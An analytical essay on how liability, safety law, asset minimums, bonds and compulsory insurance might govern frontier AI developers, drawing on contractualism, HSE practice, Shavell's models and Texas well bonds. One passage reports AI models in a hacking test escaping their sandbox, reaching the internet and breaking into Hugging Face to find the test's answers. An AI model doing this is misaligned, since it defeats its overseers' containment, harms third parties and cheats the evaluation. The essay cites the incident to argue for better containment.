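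Contractualists disagree about when to consider Jeb's objection. Before the flights, he can object only to a one-in-a-million risk, which the benefits to passengers easily outweigh. Afterwards, he can object to losing his arm, which is worse than anyone's missed holiday, so air travel seems wrong. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), Barbara Fried argues that many contractualist principles add up costs and benefits under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if they applied to everyday risks.

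Endörfer discusses a compromise proposed by the philosopher Rahul Kumar, under which airlines may fly if they take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer objects that those who judge the risk beforehand, as Kumar does, cannot justify paying Jeb for his whole loss. If Jeb's arm is worth $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is worth $1, and the airline would owe Jeb no more than it owes his unhurt neighbours, which Endörfer finds callous. He thinks contractualists who consider the harm afterwards can explain why Jeb should receive the full amount, and that their view forbids less than its critics suppose.

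Kumar's compromise requires developers both to take care and to compensate victims. Being able to pay would not excuse a developer from taking a precaution, and a developer that took every precaution would still owe its victims compensation, even if it could not pay. Ability to pay might therefore be necessary before a developer could impose some risks, but it would never be sufficient.

The argument does not apply directly to rare disasters. Endörfer focuses on routine activities that are almost certain to injure someone, and he allows that contractualists might discount a harm that will probably never happen. A single release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would qualify for the discount. But a principle that permits one such release also permits others. After 1,000 of them, if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

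### Wealth and the standard of care

Courts normally ignore the injurer's wealth when they decide how much care it should have taken. They ask what a reasonable person would have done. *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence*, a note in an American law review, says that a person may escape liability for other reasons, but the standard for judging negligence "does not vary". The Scarborough hotel case is an exception for hazards that arise naturally.

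British safety law takes the same approach in more detail. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that the Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. Under the judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice that a precaution would require in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the precaution out only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

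The word "sacrifice" leaves room for an argument about wealth. A £1 million precaution that an oil company could easily afford would ruin a small workshop, which could argue that its sacrifice was greater. HSE ruled out affordability as a factor in 2001, but the courts have been less explicit. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate, and SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality* reports that the Law Lords gave none in *R v Chargot*, a leading safety case. Lord Hope did say in that case that the law was not meant to impose "wholly unreasonable" burdens, which a small firm might quote in its defence.

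The regulator, HSE, excludes an employer's finances from consideration, but the higher courts have not clearly settled whether they should be excluded. HSE is reviewing its guidelines but says it does not intend to change the principles of its 2001 framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

The cost of a precaution may exceed its benefit by more when the danger is greater. HSE has used a factor of two for low risks to the public, up to three for risks to workers, and ten for high risks to the public. Suppose a safeguard lasting 20 years would cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 100 neighbours by 1 in 10,000. On average it would prevent 0.2 deaths, a benefit worth £330,000 at the 2008 figure. The firm would have to spend up to £660,000 if the neighbours' risk was low, and up to £3.3 million if it was high.

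Under the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, inspectors might also raise the factor if a hospital or large numbers of children or elderly people are nearby. If the risk is in the intolerable range, HSE expects the firm to reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". All these adjustments depend on the hazard and the people near it. A firm that cannot afford the precaution has to raise the money or give up the activity.

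### Fines and damages

Once a firm has broken safety rules, its fine depends heavily on its size, because courts follow a sentencing guideline that groups companies by annual turnover. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Half a century of safety enforcement* (2025) gives the bands as micro (below £2 million), small (below £10 million), medium (below £50 million) and large (£50 million or more). For a highly culpable failing that creates a high risk of death or serious injury, the fine can reach £250,000 for a micro company and £6 million for a large one. Courts can impose higher fines on the very largest companies.

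Hill Dickinson calculates that a £200,000 fine for a micro company is comparable to £4.8 million for a large one. The fines are about equally severe because they represent 10% of annual turnover for a company at the top of the micro band and 9.6% for one at the bottom of the large band. Under the guideline, courts also consider harm that might have resulted, so they can punish a firm for creating a danger even if no one was injured.

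These fines are consistent with a single standard of care. Both companies had to take the same precautions, and the larger one pays more for the same breach because a small fine would have little effect on it. A company that pays the fine must still fix the danger, so paying does not give it permission to continue the breach.

In the United States, juries have long been allowed to consider a defendant's wealth when they award punitive damages. *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* (Abraham and Jeffries, 1989) argued that judges should exclude evidence of wealth because it is irrelevant to deterrence. For example, a company that would gain $10 million by skipping a safety test has no financial reason to skip it if it expects to pay $20 million in damages, whether it owns $200 million or $200 billion. Abraham and Jeffries also objected that the practice invites juries to punish defendants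 for who they are. A jury that has seen proof of one offence by a large company may assume there were many more and punish the company for those as well.

The point about deterrence does not hold for a judgment-proof company, which could not lose the full $20 million.

Arlen reached a different result in *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?* (1992) by measuring people's welfare instead of their money. Spending $1,000 hurts a millionaire less than it hurts someone with $5,000 in savings. If the aim is to maximise total welfare, and people are averse to risk, the rich should spend more on care. Courts can induce them to do this by making them pay higher damages. Arlen doubted that courts should act on this result, because damages that rose with wealth would discourage people from accumulating it and the system would be expensive to run.

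Other economists disputed the result itself, as Arlen recounts. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson agreed with her about negligence but concluded that under strict liability neither care nor damages should depend on wealth. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that governments should redistribute money through income tax rather than through damages based on wealth. Both methods discourage work, but damages based on wealth also distort how much care people take. Christine Jolls replied that people tend to be too optimistic about accidents, so the prospect of higher damages might discourage work less than a tax would.

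Arlen's reasoning suits individuals better than AI companies, whose losses are spread across many shareholders. It also does not support letting a rich firm run more risk, because it would require the rich to take more care. None of these economists proposed that a defendant should take less care because it could afford the damages.

### Three cases

Suppose a rich company's AI system is about to take over a city's traffic lights, and its engineers expect the system to cause one death. The company could prevent the death with £3 million of extra testing, but it would prefer to put £1.65 million into a fund for the victim's family. On HSE's approach, even if the risk to each resident is low, the company must be ready to spend twice £1.65 million, or £3.3 million, to prevent the death, so it has to do the testing whether or not it sets up the fund. Kumar's compromise also requires the testing,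 because without it the company would not have taken due care.

If the testing cost £30 million, it would be too expensive even under the highest of HSE's usual factors, and the company could probably go ahead without the testing. The fund would then be a real improvement, because otherwise one family would bear the loss from a service that benefits the whole city. But if the engineers knew which resident would die, the company could no longer say that asking for consent was impossible, and it would be very unlikely to get that consent.

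The compensation argument is weakest when applied to a careful laboratory that has no money. Suppose the laboratory's safeguards limit the chance of a $500 billion disaster to 1 in 100,000, while the $200 billion developer runs a chance of 1 in 1,000. The laboratory could pay its victims nothing, so its average unpaid harm is $5 million. The developer could pay $200 billion and leave $300 billion unpaid, so its average is $300 million. Admitting the developer because of its wealth and turning the laboratory away would mean accepting sixty times as much uncompensated harm on average.

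This favours a limit based on risk, provided that a regulator can verify the laboratory's estimate. But a regulator can check a bank balance much more easily than the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a laboratory with no assets to lose has little financial reason to maintain its safeguards. A government that valued the research could pay for the laboratory's insurance and inspect the safeguards itself. If it banned the research instead, Nozick's principle would probably not entitle the scientists to compensation, since they could do other work.

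If the risk is that everyone will die, a promise to pay afterwards is worthless, because no victims, courts or company would remain. Nobody would buy the right to such a payment, so the developer could only pay in advance. At $5 million a life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of the about 8 billion people alive would cost $40 trillion. The $200 billion developer could afford a chance of at most 1 in 200,000.

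Even that calculation is too generous to the developer. The $5 million figure comes from people who accept small risks to themselves and expect their children to outlive them. Arlen notes that the price people put on a risk depends on its size and the other dangers they face, so the figure may be far too low for a risk of this kind. Some people would refuse any sum, and even one refusal would defeat the argument, because full compensation must leave no one worse off. The payment also leaves out people not yet born.

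A limit on risk can still apply in this case, but it has to take account of the number of deaths. HSE's limit for one member of the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, would not by itself forbid a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing everyone. Its limit for major accidents is one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, and under the withdrawn guidance the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. Extending that rule to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. HSE did not design its figures for such a hazard, and no developer could show that it met this limit. But the limit would be the same whether a developer had $2 billion or $200 billion.

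## Asset minimums, bonds and compulsory insurance as conditions of entry

A regulator that cannot measure a developer's risk can still check what the developer owns. Governments already do this in other industries. Florida has required companies that handle hazardous waste to show they have enough money or insurance, and many places require the same of drivers. Such a financial responsibility requirement limits who may take part without setting an acceptable level of risk.

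*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) works out when such a rule does more good than harm. In the model, the government can check people's assets but cannot see how much care they take or how much they gain from the activity. It therefore cannot order the right precautions and can only admit people or turn them away.

### Who an asset minimum keeps out

An asset minimum keeps out the poorest injurers, who take the least care and are the most willing to go ahead with activities that aren't worth the risk. But it also keeps out some who would have done more good than harm, even taking so little care.

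Someone with assets y takes part if the gain exceeds the cost of care plus expected liability, x + p(x)·y. Given that level of care, society benefits only if the gain exceeds the cost of care plus expected harm, x + p(x)·h. Excluding the person therefore helps society if the gain lies between these two amounts, but hurts it if the gain exceeds both. In the earlier illustration, the developer with $2 billion would release any model worth more than $63 million to it, but at its level of care, society gains only if the model is worth more than about $7.9 billion. An asset minimum above $2 billion would stop all the harmful releases between those figures, but also any beneficial ones worth more.

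Shavell proved that the best asset minimum is always lower than the harm. A developer with $499 billion that might cause the $500 billion disaster bears nearly all of the expected harm, so it makes nearly the right decisions, and admitting it costs society almost nothing. A minimum of $500 billion would hardly improve safety, and it would keep some products off the market that are worth far more than their risk.

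Sometimes the best asset minimum is zero. People with no assets take no care and always go ahead, so keeping them out is worthwhile only if their average gain is less than the expected harm without care, or E(g) < p(0)·h. Suppose a careless release has a 1 in 50 chance of doing $500 billion of damage, which makes the expected harm $10 billion. If the average release is worth $12 billion, the government should not set a minimum. Many of the releases would still be worth less than $10 billion, but a minimum would block the more valuable ones too, and the gains lost would exceed the harm prevented.

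An asset minimum does not make the developers it admits more careful. The $200 billion developer would pass a $100 billion test and still spend $316 million on care instead of $500 million. The rule may do more if companies respond by raising money. Shavell thought this possibility justified a higher minimum, because the rule would then exclude fewer worthwhile firms. An asset minimum would also block the simplest way of hiding assets, since a subsidiary with $2 billion would fail the test.

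### Adding insurance

Applicants can meet most real requirements with insurance as well as assets. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law requires that person to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, so the person has a stronger reason to avoid an activity that brings little benefit.

The effect on care again depends on whether the insurer can observe it. A precaution that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save the uninsured person $100, but an insurer that can observe care would take $500 off the premium for $500,000 of cover. Shavell proved that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset minimum. If the two AI developers each had to hold $500 billion in assets and cover combined, and insurers could observe their safeguards,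 both would spend $500 million on care and release only models worth more than $1 billion. That is the best outcome for society in the illustration. However, nobody sells cover on that scale, and it is far from obvious that insurers can observe care in AI.

One of Shavell's examples shows whom each rule lets in. An activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15. Only the second group should take part. The average gain is about 8.3, less than the expected harm, so it would be better if no one took part than if everyone did.

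| Assets | No rule | Asset minimum of 50 | Assets and insurance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Everyone takes part | No one | No one |
| 10 to 50 | Everyone takes part | No one | Only those who gain 15 |
| 50 or more | Only those who gain 15 | Only those who gain 15 | Only those who gain 15 |

Without a rule, people with assets below 50 have an expected liability of less than 5, so even those who would gain only 5 take part. An asset minimum of 50 excludes them, but it also excludes everyone in the same asset range who would gain 15. The insurance requirement is better because it makes each person bear a cost of 10, through the premium and any assets they still have at stake. People who would gain 5 then stay out, and those who would gain 15 buy cover if they can afford it. People with assets below 10 cannot pay the premium, so the requirement still excludes some who should take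 part.

Insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot observe how much care they take. Besides the usual moral hazard, Shavell described a kind that affects people who would go bankrupt with or without insurance. If someone with $200,000 might owe $1 million and pays a $30,000 premium for partial cover, they have only $170,000 left to lose and so less reason to be careful.

In a second example, the harm is still 100, but spending 2.49 on care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. Half the people have assets of 20 and half have 50. Within each group, half would gain 5 from the activity and half would gain 13. An asset minimum of 50 keeps the poorer people out. The richer people take care because it reduces their expected liability by 2.5, just more than it costs, and only those who gain 13 take part. An insurance requirement cannot achieve the same result. If the required coverage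 is low, the poorer people take part without taking care, causing an expected harm of 15 for a gain of at most 13. Keeping them out requires coverage above about 87, but the richer people must buy it too, and paying the premium leaves them with too little to lose for care to be worth its cost.

The example works only because 2.5 is slightly more than 2.49. It shows that an asset minimum can be the better rule, but not how often it will be. In practice, a premium unrelated to a developer's safeguards is just an extra cost, and may leave the developer with less money to lose.

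### Strangers, customers and the size of the harm

*Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell 2002) argues that asset minimums are useful only if the victims are strangers to the firm. Customers know that they will bear any loss the seller cannot pay for, so they will buy only if the product is worth that risk. They will also pay more to a seller that can compensate them, which gives rich firms a reason to publish their accounts. Once the richest firms do this, the next richest must do the same or look poorer than they are, and eventually almost every firm reveals its assets. A legal minimum would then only remove cheap suppliers that some customers were right to choose.

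A business that hires an AI coding agent for unimportant work could reasonably accept a supplier with few assets, but the strangers whom an escaped model might harm don't get to choose its developer. Conditions of entry should therefore depend on the damage a model could do to third parties, even if most lawsuits against the developer come from customers.

Shavell's results also assume that care changes the probability of an accident but not its size. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) makes the opposite assumption and finds that it may be best to ban everyone who would be unable to pay. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model escapes its developer's control, whatever the developer does. A $50 million emergency shutdown system would limit the damage to $100 billion instead of $500 billion. The system would reduce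 society's expected losses by $400 million, but it would save the developer nothing, because a developer worth $2 billion would lose everything in either case.

A developer with $120 billion could pay for all of the remaining damage, but even it would refuse to buy the system. The system would leave it with $20 billion after the accident instead of nothing, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving $20 billion is worth only $20 million. The system is worth buying only for a developer with at least $150 billion, and developers below that threshold spend nothing on limiting the damage. Shavell's argument for admitting firms that fall slightly short therefore fails, because a firm just under the threshold is as careless as one with no money. If the harm from careless firms is large enough compared with what they gain, the best minimum is the threshold itself. In this example that is $150 billion, which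 is more than the $100 billion of damage that a careful developer would cause.

Kim and Koh also found that letting firms meet the requirement with insurance improves the outcome. But the insurer in their model pays a fixed sum after any accident, so a firm that limits the damage keeps the money left over. An ordinary liability policy pays only what the firm owes, so it doesn't reward the firm for limiting the damage.

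Testing an AI model before release makes a disaster less likely, while releasing it in stages or keeping the means to shut it down makes a disaster smaller. For the second kind of safety measure, a developer that falls somewhat short of the required assets may be much more dangerous than Shavell's model implies.

### The Texas drillers

Texas has tried a rule of this kind in its oil and gas industry. A 2001 law required drillers to obtain a private bond to cover environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety record. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in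 *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need one.

About 28% of the smallest fifth of drilling firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in each year. Small firms also cut production by about 5% when they became subject to the rule, with no comparable fall when they renewed their licences in other years.

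Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 16% of oil and gas leases changed hands that year, compared with 9% in the years around it. For the more productive leases, the rate rose from 4% to 13%. These figures exclude transfers between related companies, so they do not simply reflect owners moving leases between shell companies. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thought its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

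Environmental outcomes also improved. After the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about three unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, mostly because small drillers committed fewer of them. Well blowouts fell by 69%, but this figure is the least certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to compare the whole state before and after the law. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51%.

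This is good evidence that firms with little to lose had been taking risks they would not take once someone had to back them. But Texas had more than 8,000 operators, most with annual revenues below about $1 million, while only a few firms develop frontier AI. A company deciding whether to back a driller could also look at years of spills and violations, and it knew what plugging a well costs, whereas AI developers have no comparable record of disasters.

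### Bonds that do not cover the clean-up

The Texas rule improved safety even though the bonds were much too small to pay for the clean-up. In 2024 ProPublica and Capital & Main found that Texas held $565 million in bonds, while plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost $37.9 billion. In the 15 states that produce nearly all the country's oil and gas, bonds covered less than 2% of the expected clean-up cost of $151.3 billion. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed.

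The likely explanation is that a small bond can keep out bad operators without giving the others enough reason to clean up. The company that guarantees a bond loses its own money if the driller abandons the well, so it has reason to turn down a firm with a bad record. Once a driller has the bond, its incentive to plug the well depends on the size of the bond. Oil & Gas Watch reports that Texas drillers who bond their wells individually post bonds of $2 per foot of depth, while plugging costs about $16 per foot. For a well 8,000 feet deep, the driller can forfeit $16,000 or spend about $128,000 on plugging.

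Governments have often set bonds badly even for this well-understood job. The federal minimum bond for a single oil and gas lease was $10,000 from 1960 until 2024. A company with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 bond as a company with ten. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to drillers, could ask for more, but 82% of its bonds were at the minimum. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026) puts the average bond in 2019 at $2,122 per well, against an average clean-up cost of $71,000. The Bureau raised the minimum for a lease to $150,000 in 2024. In June 2026 it proposed going back to $10,000, which the group, a budget watchdog, opposes.

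Some states have hardly required bonds. Oklahoma exempts companies from posting one if they can show a net worth of $50,000. This asset minimum would not cover the cost of plugging even one expensive well. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small for the average abandoned well, and recommended varying them with a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater.

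Companies can also sell a well before the clean-up is due. Remnant, a small Texas company, acquired hundreds of old wells in New Mexico that had passed through a series of owners, and filed for bankruptcy within four years. ProPublica reports that the wells left with Remnant and a related company had brought in about $2 billion over their lifetimes. Cleaning them up could cost the state $67 million, but the two companies had posted about $1.5 million in bonds.

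NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) describes research on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, the new owners were 5 percentage points less likely than owners of unsold wells to have plugged a well that no longer produced. Small firms were especially unlikely to do so. They were also more likely to keep a well producing, so some of these sales probably made business sense. But a bond that depends only on the current owner lets earlier owners keep their profits and leave the clean-up to someone who cannot pay. An AI developer could similarly sell an old model to a small company that takes over the duty to guard it.

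### How a bond differs from insurance

A driller can post its own cash or securities, or pay a surety company to guarantee its duties. Both arrangements differ from liability insurance.

| | The developer's own cash or securities | Guarantee from a surety company | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money | The regulator | The surety, until it has to pay | The insurer, until it has to pay |
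| Who monitors the developer | The regulator | The surety, mainly before it agrees, and the regulator afterwards | The insurer |
| When it ends | The regulator returns the money once the developer has done its duty | The guarantee ends once the developer has done its duty | Cover ends with the policy, and the insurer keeps the premium |

A developer that posts its own cash gets it back if it does what it promised, so it faces no moral hazard. A surety that has to pay can usually claim the money back from the developer, so the developer's own assets are still at stake, whereas an insurer normally bears the loss itself.

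A cash bond does not increase how much harm a developer can pay for. If a developer with $2 billion in assets posts $500 million, victims can still collect at most $2 billion. The bond does keep the $500 million out of reach of the developer's lenders, and it stops the owners from paying that money to themselves or moving it to another company. Only money from an outsider, such as a surety or insurer, increases what victims can collect.

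### What an AI bond could secure

A well bond secures a definite job whose cost engineers can estimate and whose completion inspectors can verify. A bond for whatever damage an AI model might do would have no such definite cost or end point. The damage could reach $500 billion or more, and no developer could post a bond that large.

A dangerous model whose developer has gone bankrupt is the closest equivalent to an unplugged well. Someone has to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or destroy every copy. But the creditors may prefer to sell the weights to the highest bidder. If guarding the model costs $20 million a year and a regulator might need three years to find a safe owner or dispose of it, a $60 million bond would cover the cost. A regulator could also use a bond to secure duties such as testing before release, watching for misuse and reporting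 accidents.

A bond of this kind could be much smaller than the harm from a possible disaster and still make developers more careful. The $50 million precaution discussed earlier cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the developer has no other reason to take it. If the developer forfeits its bond only after a disaster, the bond must exceed $50 billion to make the precaution worthwhile. If a regulator would instead catch half of all developers that skipped the precaution and keep their bonds, a bond of slightly more than $100 million would be enough, and the $2 billion developer could post it.

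The smaller bond depends on a regulator that knows which precautions to require and can tell whether a developer has taken them. It is in effect a fine the developer pays in advance, so the developer cannot avoid it by going bankrupt. It would also do almost nothing for the victims of a $500 billion disaster.

No one appears to have published a detailed plan for a refundable bond like this for AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, which are closer to insurance. Investors would put money into a special fund, and the developer would pay them 10% to 14% of that sum a year. If an AI catastrophe met the conditions in the contract, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Regulators could require this cover for a licence.

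Five large developers paying about $10 million a year each would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.1% of the cost of the $500 billion disaster. According to the proposal, the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. Investors, not the developer, would lose the money in the fund, so the developer's incentive to be careful would come mainly from its annual payment, which would rise if independent assessors gave it a poor safety score.

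### Openly released models

A bond is hardest to design for a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't shut down these copies, so there is no clean-up for a bond to pay for and no point at which the danger has clearly ended.

A regulator could hold the bond for a fixed period instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, suggests one possible length. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that its published weights cause within five years, even if someone else has modified the model. A catastrophe includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. The bill does not require a bond or insurance,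 so a developer with few assets could be liable for all of the harm but able to pay for very little of it. A five-year bond would at least guarantee part of the payment.

The developer would have to post the bond before releasing the weights, because afterwards the regulator could no longer threaten to stop the release. If a surety charged 2% a year, a five-year, $1 billion bond would cost the developer $100 million. That might be a minor expense for a large company, but it could be impossible for a group that gives its model away. Over the five years, the danger might fall as defences improve and newer models replace the old one, or rise if people discover new ways to misuse it. Anyone harmed after the fifth year would have no bond to claim on. One country's bond requirement would also not apply to a developer in another country, even though anyone can download that developer's weights.

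For open models, the money at stake can influence only what the developer does before release, including whether it releases the weights. A regulator would probably do better to focus on the release decision and treat the bond as partial compensation if the release causes harm.

### Who would be shut out

The strongest objection to all these rules is that they keep out people who should take part. Shavell thought this was a smaller problem for firms than for individuals. A person who enjoys driving can't use that enjoyment to pay a premium, but a firm can borrow against its future profits. If insurers can observe care, and a project is worth more than its cost plus its expected harm, a firm should be able to raise the money for full insurance.

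This answer does not help universities or developers who give their models away, because most of the benefit of their work goes to other people. Suppose an open model would bring the public $2 billion in benefits and cause $500 million in expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but full insurance would cost at least $500 million, and the developer has no profits to borrow against. An asset minimum would also exclude the developer. These developers are in the same position as Shavell's drivers, even if they are legally companies.

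The Future of Life Institute would exempt accredited universities from its strict liability rule, although other laws would still apply to them. This protects research, but people harmed by a university's model would usually have to prove negligence. A model is no less dangerous because a university trained it, so it would be safer to exempt work that cannot do much damage, regardless of who does it, such as training small models or studying a dangerous one in a secure laboratory. If a university wants to release something as powerful as a company's frontier model, a public body that thinks the release worthwhile could post the bond.

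At the frontier, a modest bond would exclude few developers beyond those that training costs already exclude. Under the model bill's suggested threshold, its rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A company that can pay for that much computing can probably also find $60 million to ensure that someone guards the model if the company fails. A $100 billion asset minimum, by contrast, would exclude all but a few of the world's richest companies.

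Texas could lose hundreds of drillers and still have thousands, and the price of oil depends on a world market. But if a rule left only two or three frontier AI developers, they could charge more and put more pressure on the officials who license them. Shavell's analysis leaves this problem out because he assumed a competitive industry in which no firm can influence the price. Having fewer developers might slow the race that leads them to skip precautions, but even two could still race each other. The remaining developers would still not be rich enough to take the right care against the largest disasters, such as the $16 trillion pandemic in the earlier example.

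Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants to limit compulsory insurance to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A small company that adapts someone else's model would not have to buy it. He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns, since it would then be relying largely on its own money. He thinks the ideal insurer would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual for frontier developers, which would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's accidents.

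Developers that insure one another against disasters have good reason to inspect one another closely. But if the law required every frontier developer to have this insurance, the existing developers could keep out a new rival by refusing to cover it or charging it too much. A newcomer would need a right to appeal to the regulator, or another way to meet the requirement, such as a bond.

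## Can insurers judge and price AI risk?

As Shavell's model showed, compulsory insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is and sets its premium accordingly. Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers could judge this for frontier AI. Car insurers can learn from millions of crashes, but no AI disaster has yet happened on the scale that worries governments, and the technology changes every few months.

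### Insurers in place of auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) proposes giving insurers the job that several pending bills would give to licensed private auditors. Under most of these bills, the developer would choose and pay its auditor. An auditor that wants repeat business would therefore have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

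An insurer is in a different position because its own capital is at stake. It loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. Its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep checking on the developer. If it finds a problem, it can threaten to withdraw cover unless the developer fixes it.

Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down and needed impartial tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. Strangers harmed by an AI model don't have the influence that buyers have. Car insurance is a closer parallel, because insurers pay for injuries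 to people outside the car. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Under Weil's plan, an insurer would set the premium using facts it can observe before anything goes wrong. These include how much computing power the developer used to train the model, how the model performed in capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer has released it. If the evidence is unclear, the insurer would charge more, which would give the developer a reason to let outsiders examine its systems.

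The policy would cover the whole company for a year at a time, and ordinary updates would not change it. The insurer would have to make a new assessment if the company undertook a new frontier training run or published the weights of a model previously available only through its own service, or if anyone discovered abilities beyond those the insurer had assessed. Insurers already adjust workers' compensation premiums in this way, charging an estimate at the start of the year and correcting it when they know the employer's actual payroll.

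Weil thinks the government's role would be fairly simple, because it would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent without having to decide which models were safe. But the right minimum depends on how much harm a developer's models could do, so officials would still need some technical judgement to set it.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, defends the auditors. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the auditor model, paid for the paper. It points out that the rating agencies had no public licence that could be revoked, whereas state bills would license AI auditors and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer could also rely on an auditor's report and still pay claims with its own money. The auditor model is fairly compatible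 with Weil's proposal, since he would let an insurer hire an outside firm to do the testing. He mainly wants that firm to answer to someone who loses money if the assessment is wrong.

### Where the premium stops working

Weil concedes that premiums will hardly respond to the most extreme risks. A policy pays only up to its limit, and an insurer cannot lose more than its own capital. The $50 million precaution discussed earlier cuts the chance of the $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $500 million to society. An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover would save only $1 million on average if the developer took the precaution, so even with perfect information it would offer a discount of only about $1 million.

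Weil says that when a disaster is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims often make catastrophes less likely. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment. According to CSIS, the models found a flaw in the barrier, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Better containment would have prevented this break-in and might also prevent a far more dangerous escape. Suppose the $50 million precaution also cut the chance of a $500 million break-in from 15% to 5%. The insurer would save another $50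 million on average, and the discount could cover the precaution's whole cost.

The overlap will be smaller for other safeguards. A filter that stops a model from helping someone design a virus may prevent almost no ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to reward it.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout examines when insurance reduces harm in any industry, even though an insured firm has less to lose and so less reason to take care (moral hazard). His first condition is that firms take too little care without insurance. An insurer may then be able to get them to take more, and this benefit can outweigh the moral hazard. If a firm already took the right amount of care, insurance could only weaken its incentive.

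Trout found little evidence that the largest AI developers were judgment-proof in the usual sense of being unable to pay damages, so his case for insuring them depends more on other reasons why they may be careless. The finding is not reassuring about a $500 billion disaster, though, because that loss would far exceed the upper limit of commercial insurance, which he put at about $20 billion.

Each AI developer does too little safety research because it pays for the work and rivals can copy the results. An insurer that covers most of an industry gains when any of its customers becomes safer, so it has a reason to fund research they can all use. American car insurers have funded work on better headlights for this reason.

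Another reason is that managers, who often hold a post for only a few years, tend to neglect rare disasters. Insurers have to plan further ahead, because regulators check that they could survive a very bad year. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over a year, so it should fail about once in 200 years.

However, premiums would not end the race between developers. If a firm can already pay for the harm it might do, a fair premium spreads the expected cost over time but does not change it, so the firm would still gain as much from finishing first. Trout thinks insurers can help only if they do more than charge premiums, for instance by requiring safeguards, inspecting the developer or refusing to cover it. He expects this to set a minimum level of safety, which may still be below the best level.

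Trout's second condition is that insurers must make enough effort to offset the moral hazard they create. The table lists the circumstances that affect whether they do and compares them with frontier AI.

| | Insurance is more likely to reduce harm if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | They are strangers, because customers already put pressure on the seller | Strangers are at risk in many of the worst accidents |
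| Losses | They are rare and the policies are large, so the insurer cannot wait to learn from claims | The losses fit, but the policies are small |
| Pace of change | The risk changes slowly enough for the insurer to follow it | The risk changes very quickly |
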